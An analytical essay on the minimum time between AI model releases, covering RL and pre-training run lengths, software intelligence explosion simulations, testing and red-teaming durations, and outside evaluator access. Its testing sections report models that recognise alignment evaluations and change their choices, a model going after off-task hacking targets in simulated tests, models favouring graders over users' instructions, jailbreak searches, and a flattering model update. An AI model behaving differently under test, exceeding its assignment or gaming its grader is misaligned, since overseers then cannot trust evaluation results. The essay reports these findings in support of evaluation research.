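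The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours and made 7,400 updates. The study used 80 GPUs for a single run, so at that rate this one would have lasted about 52 days. If it kept to the study's usual limit of 14,000 generated tokens and usual lag cap of 8, serial generation at 100 tokens a second would account for only about 1.3 of those days. Nearly all the rest was work that more chips could have shared. R1-Zero took almost the same number of GPU-hours, on older chips, and finished in about a sixth of the 52 days.

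Three papers give run lengths for smaller projects. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers models with 32 billion weights, trained on 256 H100 GPUs. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used six training GPUs to teach models with 4 and 9 billion weights to keep useful notes during long tasks. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) tested two methods on one machine with eight H200 GPUs. With one of the methods, episodes took 107 seconds on average, partly because the model had to wait for its tools.

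| Run | GPUs | Updates | Length of run | Average time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 512 | 10,400 | 198 hours | 69 seconds |
| Mathematics, 8 billion weights (Khatri and colleagues) | 80 | 7,400 | about 1,250 hours | 10 minutes |
| Reasoning, 32 billion weights (*Correctness vs Efficiency*) | 256 | 8,000 | 44 hours | 20 seconds |
| Coding agent, 32 billion weights (*Correctness vs Efficiency*) | 256 | 4,000 | 16 hours | 14 seconds |
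| Note-keeping, 4 and 9 billion weights (*Coding Agent Memory Post-training*) | 6 | 200 | 20–24 hours | 6–7 minutes |
| Learning from deployment (*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*) | 8 | 113 | 18–24 hours | 10–13 minutes |

The number of updates varies so much partly because updates differ in size. One developer may use a few dozen episodes per update and another may use thousands. Within limits, a developer can choose fewer, larger updates, which shifts work from steps that must run in order to work that more chips can speed up.

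None of these runs produced a leading commercial model in 2026. Garg and Li, who worked on RL at OpenAI before founding Applied Compute, said in 2025 that the big labs' runs last several weeks. They said their own company aims to deliver a specialised model within days. They didn't say how much of the big labs' run time was serial.

Measurements of idle hardware suggest that much of the delay in ordinary runs is avoidable. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the trainer spent between 30% and 74% of its time waiting, even though training was asynchronous, mainly because the generator couldn't produce useful episodes fast enough. In the 74% case, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so it learned nothing from them. More chips for generation and harder problems would have eliminated most of the waiting.

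### Longer tasks against faster training

The minimum is roughly N × L / (v × (k + 1)), where L is the number of tokens in the longest episode and v is the number of tokens the model writes per second. Longer tasks increase L, and developers are working on N, v and k.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) found that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models take less time than people, but longer tasks generally require more tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimated that training on tasks of about an hour and a half, then the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do, would already take more than a million tokens per episode.

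The same essay points out that the model learns little from each of these episodes. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the episode. This is a serious problem for cost but a smaller one for speed, because a developer can run thousands of episodes at the same time. The problem lengthens the training run only once larger batches stop helping and the developer needs more updates instead.

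Long episodes also slow the research that comes before a successful run. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next, and he called this "the strongest case for long timelines". The formula gives the time for one successful run. If the developer has to try three reward schemes one after another, the serial time triples.

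But generation is getting faster. Speculative decoding also uses spare computing power to shorten an episode. A procedure that takes little computation predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. When Qin and colleagues based the predictions on other attempts at the same task, the average number of tokens gained per check rose from 1.85 to 2.85 in a simulation. Generation also need not slow down as much in very long episodes as it once did. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the computation per token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. If a model could write 1,000 tokens a second instead of 100, a million-token episode would take no longer than the 100,000-token episode in the example above.

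Better credit assignment, or working out which parts of an episode deserve the reward, could save even more time. If a programming task has ten stages and software can test each one, the model can learn from the first stage as soon as it ends, so the longest wait is for one stage rather than the whole task. Both the Oxford Martin essay and Epoch AI suggest rewards for partial success. These rewards suit tasks with clear milestones, but are less useful when an early mistake stays hidden until the end, as with a database design that fails only under heavy use. Some outcomes take weeks to appear in the world, and no scoring method inside the training run can supply them.

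Developers can also stop sooner. Khatri and colleagues found that the improvement from RL follows an S-shaped curve. If C is now the computation spent so far, the share of the possible improvement that a run has achieved is

1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C_mid is the computation needed to get halfway and B measures how steep the curve is. For their standard method, C_mid was about 2,500 GPU-hours and B about 1.9. A run of 8,000 GPU-hours therefore achieves about 90% of the possible gain, and one twice as long about 97%. A lab trying to set a record will want the last 7%, but a lab that releases a new version every few weeks might reasonably stop at 90% and start the next round with better tasks.

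Developers can also make some of the updates in parallel. DeepSeek trains separate copies of a model on different kinds of task or with different software tools, merges the results, and starts new runs from the merged model. In the last stage of training, a single model learns from more than 40 of these specialised "teachers". The updates within each copy still run one after another. Merging or teaching also adds a stage to the critical path, so this approach makes sense only when the separate runs are long.

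The training limit matters much more for some kinds of retraining than for others. Teaching a coding assistant a function's new name might take 20 updates with episodes of 5,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the serial minimum is about 17 minutes even without any lag, so training can't explain why such a fix would take weeks. General retraining that includes million-token tasks would take at least 2.6 to 6.4 days at the same speed, with 200 to 500 updates and a lag cap of 8. Ten times faster generation would cut that to between 6 and 15 hours, unless the developer used the extra speed to train on tasks ten times as long.

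## New base models: why they take months and whether faster research would shorten them

RL and other post-training can only work with the base model a developer already has. Pre-training fixes the number of weights and their arrangement in layers, and most of a model's general knowledge comes from the text it is trained on at that stage. A developer that wants a larger model, a better arrangement of layers or a very different mix of text therefore usually has to start again from random weights.

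New base models are much rarer than new version numbers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). The Deep Feed's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5* (2026) described it as the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which came out about 14 months earlier, in February 2025.

### Why developers choose long runs

The computation in a training run depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. A developer with a fixed set of chips can triple the computation by training for three months instead of one. Small developers have little choice but to train for longer. Pre-training the model described in *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, and with 64 GPUs it would have taken about five months.

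The largest developers have far more choice. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. By December 2025, one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). If a single run of that size could use the whole site efficiently, it would take about 31 hours. But developers want more capable models than GPT-4, so they have mostly used new chips for bigger runs. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

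The runs have also become longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects this trend to end around 2027, because a run that lasts more than about nine months would lose out to one that started later.

### The nine-month upper limit

The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a certain date. Starting early gives it more months of computing, while starting late lets it use better chips and algorithms for the whole run. If the training a dollar can buy improves at a continuous rate of g per year, a run of L years that ends on the deadline achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

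L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can install new chips during the run but has to keep the algorithm it started with. Using their original growth rates, they got a limit of 10.2 months.

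Critics doubt that developers choose the length of their runs this way. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually gets a developer no better hardware. The chips also remain useful after the run ends, so buying many of them for a short run is less wasteful than the model implies. And developers worry about losing customers to a rival that releases first. These are good objections to the model as a description of behaviour, but most of them are reasons for shorter runs, so they do little to weaken the case for the upper limit. In practice, runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

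The limit is of little use for estimating how short a run could be. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer renting a small share of the available chips should wait until just before its deadline and then train very briefly on many chips, rather than train for nine months on far fewer.

### How short a run could be

Pre-training updates must happen one after another, as in RL, although there are no episodes to wait for. Each update uses the model's errors in predicting one batch of text. The number of updates is the amount of text divided by the batch size, so a developer with more chips can use larger batches and make fewer updates.

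This works only up to a point. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the weights should change, but once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a critical batch size, B_crit. To reach a given level of quality with batches of size B, a run needs

text = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

updates = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

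where D_min is the least text that could be enough and S_min the fewest updates. At the critical size, the run needs twice the minimum of each. If the developer makes the batches four times larger still, the updates fall from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum, but the text rises from 2 to 5 times. It would be paying for 2.5 times as much computation to make 37.5% fewer updates.

Larger training runs can make good use of larger batches. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula to 246 training runs and found that the best batch size grows roughly as the amount of text to the power 0.57. With 100 times as much text, the best batch is about 14 times larger, so the run needs only about 7 times as many updates. Developers also commonly increase the batch size during a run, which shortens training without making the model worse, according to *Seesaw* (2025).

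The other way to use more chips is to split each update among them. The chips can divide the batch, the layers, or the calculations within a layer, but they have to exchange their results. As a developer adds chips, each one's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to exchange, so the chips eventually spend most of their time waiting. The layers also have to run in order, because each one works on the output of the one before.

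Epoch AI assumes four exchanges per layer in each update, with a delay of 9 microseconds each. In a model with 120 layers, those delays add up to about 4.3 milliseconds per update. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 3.75 million updates, so the shortest possible training time under these assumptions would be about 4.5 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by comparison, took about two months to train on around 16,000 GPUs.

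No developer could get close to 4.5 hours at a sensible cost. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a theoretical model to study when extra chips start to be wasted. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper, the largest run that can finish within three months while using its chips efficiently is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no number of chips could finish a run in that time. In 2024 Epoch AI expected leading runs to reach the first limit in around three years.

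The second limit tightens quickly for shorter runs. If the batch size and number of layers stay the same, the size of the largest model that can be trained is proportional to the length of the run, and the computation needed to train it grows with the square of its size. A one-month run could therefore use at most a ninth as much computation as a three-month run.

Both limits depend on how fast the critical batch size grows, which is still uncertain for the largest models. Epoch AI calculated that, with a faster growth rate from another team's experiments, training would start to waste chips at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Schaipp's result also supports faster growth than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, although it concerns the best batch size for a fixed amount of text, which is a slightly different quantity.

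A shortage of new text would instead favour smaller batches. These work better when developers train on the same text many times, probably because their noise makes the model less likely to memorise. Min (2026) found in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that a model with 1.5 billion weights did best with batches of about 262,000 tokens, around a fifth to a third of the size given by formulas for a single pass through the data. More chips were sometimes a disadvantage. A large batch on 64 GPUs gave the best result when there was time for only 8,000 updates, but a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better when there was time for 32,000.

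Min also estimated what this might mean for a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. Getting nearly everything possible out of that text would take about 214 passes and 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds per update on 6,144 GPUs, the run would last 22.6 years. Spreading each update over eight times as many GPUs would make the run only 3.75 times faster, so it would still take six years and would use more than twice as many chip-hours. Min presents this as an illustration, since it extrapolates far from small models and no developer would train for that long. With a deadline, a developer would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model.

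### What faster research would change

Training is only part of the time between base models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs, including experiments to decide what goes into them. Suppose a new base model takes 12 months of research and 3 months of training. If AI systems made the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 15 months to 4.2, and training would be more than 70% of it. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to shorten the training run.

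Sevilla and colleagues' formula also implies that faster research would shorten training runs. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, g would rise from 1.4 to about 8.6. The longest worthwhile run, beyond which a model would be out of date before it finished training, would fall from 8.6 months to about six weeks.

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined whether retraining would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. He concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it, because developers can use some of their progress to shorten training.

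Suppose researchers find a way to train equally good models with half the computation. The developer can then train a better model with the same computation as before, or an equally good model in half the time. Davidson roughly estimates that, ignoring retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole process, the developer also has to halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling. This raises the number of doublings needed from about five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

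Over those six doublings, software becomes 64 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of 32 to improve the model and a factor of 2 to shorten the run, so a 100-day run becomes a 50-day run. After four rounds, or 24 doublings, the run would take about six days. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If one doubling in efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two.

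Davidson also built a simple simulation in which retraining caused a much longer delay. The simulation begins just after a developer has trained an AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. Algorithms are then improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The developer uses half of its computing power for research and half to keep training the model. The further training adds little at first to the 100 days already done, and after 60 days the effective total has grown by only 60%. The simulation runs until software efficiency becomes infinite, a mathematical endpoint that stands in for whatever limit progress would really reach.

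| Doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day first run | Months with a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the middle case, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first run takes only 30 days. Both increases are far more than 20% because the simulation assumes that research suddenly becomes ten times faster while training still takes 100 days. In the theoretical analysis, developers shorten their runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time research is that fast.

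Which version is more realistic depends largely on how suddenly AI takes over research. Epoch AI found that training runs were getting longer even as algorithms improved, which is some evidence for the longer delays. But developers had little reason to shorten runs while research took most of the time between models. If AI speeds up research over several years, developers will have time to shorten their runs.

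Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later added the extra doubling to a larger simulation covering a wide range of assumptions. This barely changed the results. The chance of ten years of AI progress happening in one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without. In their model, retraining also makes slowdowns milder, since developers can let runs get longer again when progress slows, and this kept the figure from falling. However, they had already allowed for training time in their estimate of the initial speed of progress, so the comparison tests only how retraining affects the acceleration after that.

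### Whether half the computation takes half the time

Davidson's analysis assumes that developers can split training among enough chips, and he warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't. How much this matters depends on the source of the efficiency gain. If a new algorithm lets a model learn as much from half the text, the run needs half as many updates, and the same chips can finish it in half the time without splitting the work any further. But if the gain comes from making the model smaller, the number of updates may stay the same. To halve the training time, each update then has to take half as long, which becomes impossible once communication between chips takes up most of that time.

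The simulation's first run, at 10^29 FLOP, is large enough for this to be a problem. It is five times the size at which Epoch AI expected a three-month run to start wasting chips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions of 120 layers, 4-million-token batches and 20 tokens of text per weight, communication delays would total about a week. Updates that need less compute could shorten the run from 100 days to 50, 25 and then 12.5, but not to six, because the delays alone would take longer. Batches ten times larger would cut the delays to about 17 hours. Six-day runs are therefore physically possible if large batches still work at that scale, or if much of the progress comes from learning more from less text. Neither is certain, and Min's results suggest that large batches will work less well if developers have to reuse their text many times.

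### Progress that needs no new base model

The simulation also leaves out improvements that developers can make without pre-training, such as better post-training, better tool use and cheaper ways of running a model. Davidson acknowledges that these could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch. The 5-month and 16-month figures are therefore better read as two extremes, one in which developers can apply every improvement immediately and one in which all of them must wait for pre-training.

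Davidson and Houlden's assumptions give a rough idea of where the truth might lie between these possibilities. They cite an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, and guess that including post-training gains shortens this to 6 months. On those figures, post-training would account for about 30% of efficiency gains. Its share could be larger when a developer puts off a new base model. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. OpenAI broke with that pattern for GPT-5, which it released during the 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

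## The view that testing sets the minimum: evaluation and red-teaming

Training DeepSeek's base model into R1 took about 80 hours. A laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology took eight weeks, about 17 times as long. People who think testing sets the minimum expect gaps like this to persist. Testing must continue until someone has enough evidence to release the model, while a training run ends after a set number of updates. More chips shorten training but do much less to speed up a test that depends on people or living cells.

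Different tests can run at the same time, so the testing stage lasts at least as long as the slowest of them. Repairs come on top. If the developer has to go through R rounds of repairs, then

T_testing = T_slowest + R × (T_repair + T_retest)

If the slowest test takes a week, each repair takes two days and each retest takes three, then a testing stage with two rounds of repair and retesting lasts 17 days. Faster training would shorten only the repairs, which account for four of those days.

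Rough estimates for a large general model are:

| Part of testing | Likely length | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | a few hours to 2 days | The longest task, and how many attempts the developer can run at once |
| Hands-on testing by experts | 3 days to 2 weeks | How fast experts can explore an unfamiliar model |
| Red-teaming | 1 to 4 weeks | The number of rounds of attack, repair and retest |
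| Trials with human participants | 2 days on a computer, 8 weeks in a laboratory | How fast people work and cells grow |
| Outside evaluation | less than a week to 4 months | The access that the developer grants |

The figures for human trials and outside evaluation come from published cases. The other figures are inferences from how the work proceeds. A small update may not need every part of the testing.

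### Automated benchmarks

An automated benchmark is a set of tasks that software can score. No attempt depends on another, so a developer with enough computers can run them all at once. If a test needs n attempts of t hours each, and the developer can run c of them at a time, it takes about

T = t × n/c

and never less than t.

Finding a rare fault takes many attempts. If a fault appears in a fraction p of attempts, the chance that n attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% sure of catching a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts, testers therefore need about 30,000 attempts. If each attempt lasts two hours and 3,000 can run at once, the test takes 20 hours.

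Writing a benchmark can take longer than running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The benchmark covers June to August 2026, and OpenAI published the results on 1 September. Developers can prepare most tests months ahead, but not one whose value depends on being newer than the model's training data.

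### Why longer tasks make tests longer

The research nonprofit METR expresses the length of task that a model can manage as a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers first estimate how long a human expert would take over each task, then fit a logistic curve to the model's results. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, such a curve has the form

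P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

The 27 hours are the time a human would take, and the model usually finishes much sooner. At 100 tokens a second, it generates a million tokens in just under three hours, but the programs it runs can add a lot of time. If the task includes training a small model overnight, that step takes as long for an AI as for a human.

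Even so, longer tasks mean longer tests. If the attempts in the example above lasted 20 hours instead of two, the test would take more than eight days on the same computers. Ten times as many computers would bring it back to 20 hours, the minimum, because each attempt takes that long.

Someone also has to check how the model got its results. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. AI systems can do much of this reading, but people still have to decide what counts as a fair success. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for reward hacking and other effects that could make a result invalid. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated questionable attempts.

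Some long tasks have no answer that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Such a test takes as long as the researchers need to read and judge the designs, no matter how quickly the models produce them.

Tasks also become too easy as models improve. To fit the curve, testers need tasks that the model usually fails, so a model with a 27-hour horizon needs tasks that would take a person a week or more. At METR's measured rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Paying several skilled people to spend seven weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, and METR already relies on estimates of human time for some of its longest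 tasks. Testers can prepare tasks before a checkpoint exists, so this work delays a release only when models master the existing tasks faster than people can write new ones.

### Experts and red teams

Experts can find abilities that a benchmark doesn't cover. In OpenAI's expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it. It did something similar with an operating system. Partly because of these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety rules.

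The repairs that followed took longer than most tests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. This supports the view that testing sets the minimum, although much of the time was spent on fixing and retesting.

Red-teaming has no natural end, because testers can always try another attack. It also takes longer as safeguards improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's announcement of the institute's first report on the most advanced systems, the time the institute's red team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still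 found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes τ hours of searching on average. The chance of finding none in H hours is then e^(−H/τ), so a red team has to search for about 3τ hours without success to be 95% confident that the average is at least τ. Showing this for an average of eight hours takes 24 hours of searching, which a small team can do in a day. For an average of 1,000 hours, it takes 3,000 hours, or seven and a half weeks for ten people working full time. A hundred people could do it in less than a week, but only if they didn't repeat each other's attempts.

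Adding staff speeds up repairs less, because the red team can't attack a repaired model until the repair is made. For Astra, OpenAI checked that every jailbreak from earlier testing periods still failed, then began a new wave of attacks. New training methods had raised the refusal rate for cyber jailbreak attempts to 91.5%, from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A change that large could also make a model refuse legitimate requests, so the developer has to repeat some of the ordinary tests.

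### Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Benchmarks measure what a model knows, but developers and governments also want to find out whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do harm. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the eight-week trial explains that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on laboratory questions in their own specialities, but nobody could tell from this whether it would help a novice do laboratory work.

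The research organisation Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025. According to its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks that together represented the laboratory work needed to make a virus. One randomly assigned group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

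The main result of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Each group had about 76 people, so four people completed the tasks in one and five in the other, a difference that means very little. The AI group did better at growing cells, where it needed less time and fewer attempts, and it was ahead on 16 of 17 steps. But the steps aren't independent, since someone who is good at one is probably good at the next, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

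A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. They could all work during the same eight weeks if the organisers had enough laboratory space.

The eight weeks would be much harder to shorten, because cells grow at their own pace and a participant who spoils a culture has to start again. Using a robot would defeat the purpose of the trial, which is to find out what beginners can do with their own hands. AI could speed up the planning and analysis, which also take months. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

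Trials on a computer are faster. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI did substantially better. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a two-day test can't replace an eight-week one, because success on a computer may not carry over to physical work.

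A developer can still avoid the eight-week wait by assuming the model is dangerous. If the short test shows that the model helps novices, the developer can add the safeguards a dangerous model would need and release it without waiting for the laboratory results. These safeguards will make the model less useful to some legitimate researchers. The laboratory trial therefore sets the minimum time only for a developer that wants to prove it can safely leave the safeguards out.

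### How long outside testers get

The best-known evidence that companies cut testing short is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models, including o3, whereas GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one of them thought more powerful models called for more caution.

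The complaint was also about what OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models trained further on specialist material, to see how dangerous someone intent on misuse could make them. This testing requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models.

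OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no standard required the specialist training, and said the company followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Automation can explain part of the reduction, since software can run in hours the kind of question-and-answer tests that once took people weeks, but it can't explain how experts could explore a new model and then check the repairs in a week. The episode also shows that testing limits the cycle differently from training. A developer can't skip the updates in a training run, but it can release a model before testers have finished, unless a law or its own rules prevent it. Competition encourages early release, so the actual testing time may be well below what testers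 think they need.

By 2026, the outside testers working with OpenAI had deeper access in some respects. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication. METR's staff capacity is limited, so it may not have a time horizon for a model until some time after release, and it skips some models altogether.

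In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter arrangement of six weeks from early December. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

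These periods are far longer than the days that testers had for o3, but they don't delay any particular release. A developer that kept to Google DeepMind's autumn schedule of one model about every 16 days would release seven models in Apollo's four months. Transluce may publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. Assessments like these can expose weak testing methods and so improve the tests for later models, but a fault in the current model may reach users before assessors find it.

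The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes this difference, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of testers but made the same criticism. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and waiting for a decision could use up much of that time.

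### What more time can't fix

Longer tests are of limited use if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the test transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.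 Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

A simple example shows why extra days wouldn't help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it takes a situation to be real, but in only 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate is

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.176%

If the model never had this suspicion in real use, the true rate would be 2%, about 11 times the test's estimate of 0.176%. Running the test ten times as long would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

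The same problem makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation that also contained tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's behaviour may well have improved, since OpenAI had trained it to respect such limits, but a model that had become better at recognising traps would get the same score.

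Testers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, but at a suspicion rate of 96%, only 40 of every 1,000 cases would be free of suspicion. Those 40 might also be unrepresentative, because the cases that raise the least suspicion could be the ones with the fewest opportunities to misbehave. Better evidence requires tests that closely resemble real work, or reliable ways to read a model's internal state. Developing either is a research problem that a longer testing period before each release would not solve.

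### Testing throughout training

The main reply to critics of short testing periods is that a developer can start testing before the model is finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. If assessors had already spent weeks on a similar model, a few days with the last version might be enough. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, but a former technical employee said that relying on them was bad practice.

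Early testing can also catch faults before a company's own staff use a model, which they do before the public. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before internal use. A fault found at that stage is easier to fix, and developers can fix it while other training continues.

How well the reply works depends on what the developer is testing. Abilities usually grow fairly steadily during training, so an earlier result can be a good guide. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 50% on a test of a dangerous ability, last week's checkpoint scored 20%, and a week of training has never added more than five points. A quick test of the final checkpoint is enough. If last week's score had been 47%, the developer would need to run the full set of tests again.

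Behaviour is less predictable. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as RL continues, models can increasingly follow their grader's preferences over users' instructions. A model that follows instructions well early in a run may therefore do so less reliably by the end. Changes can also interact. OpenAI thought the flattery in its withdrawn GPT-4o update might have come from several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, a problem that only tests on the final combination could have caught.

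Continuous testing can still remove most of the delay. In the 17-day example, the first week of tests and both repairs could happen during training, leaving only three days of retesting for the final checkpoint. If another fault turned up in that retest, repairing it and retesting would add five days.

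## The view that some failures appear only in real use: staged rollout

Testers can check only for failures they think of, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will be used in situations nobody thought of. People who think real use sets the minimum cycle time argue that a developer has to watch a new version in use before trusting it, however well the tests went. Developers usually do this through a staged rollout, which limits the harm and can take hours or weeks, depending on the kind of failure they are watching for.

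### How a staged rollout works

Cloud computing companies were using staged rollout before ChatGPT existed. At each stage, the developer gives the new version more traffic only if nothing goes wrong during a set waiting period. Engineers call the first small group a canary, after the birds miners took underground to detect gas, and call the waiting period bake time.

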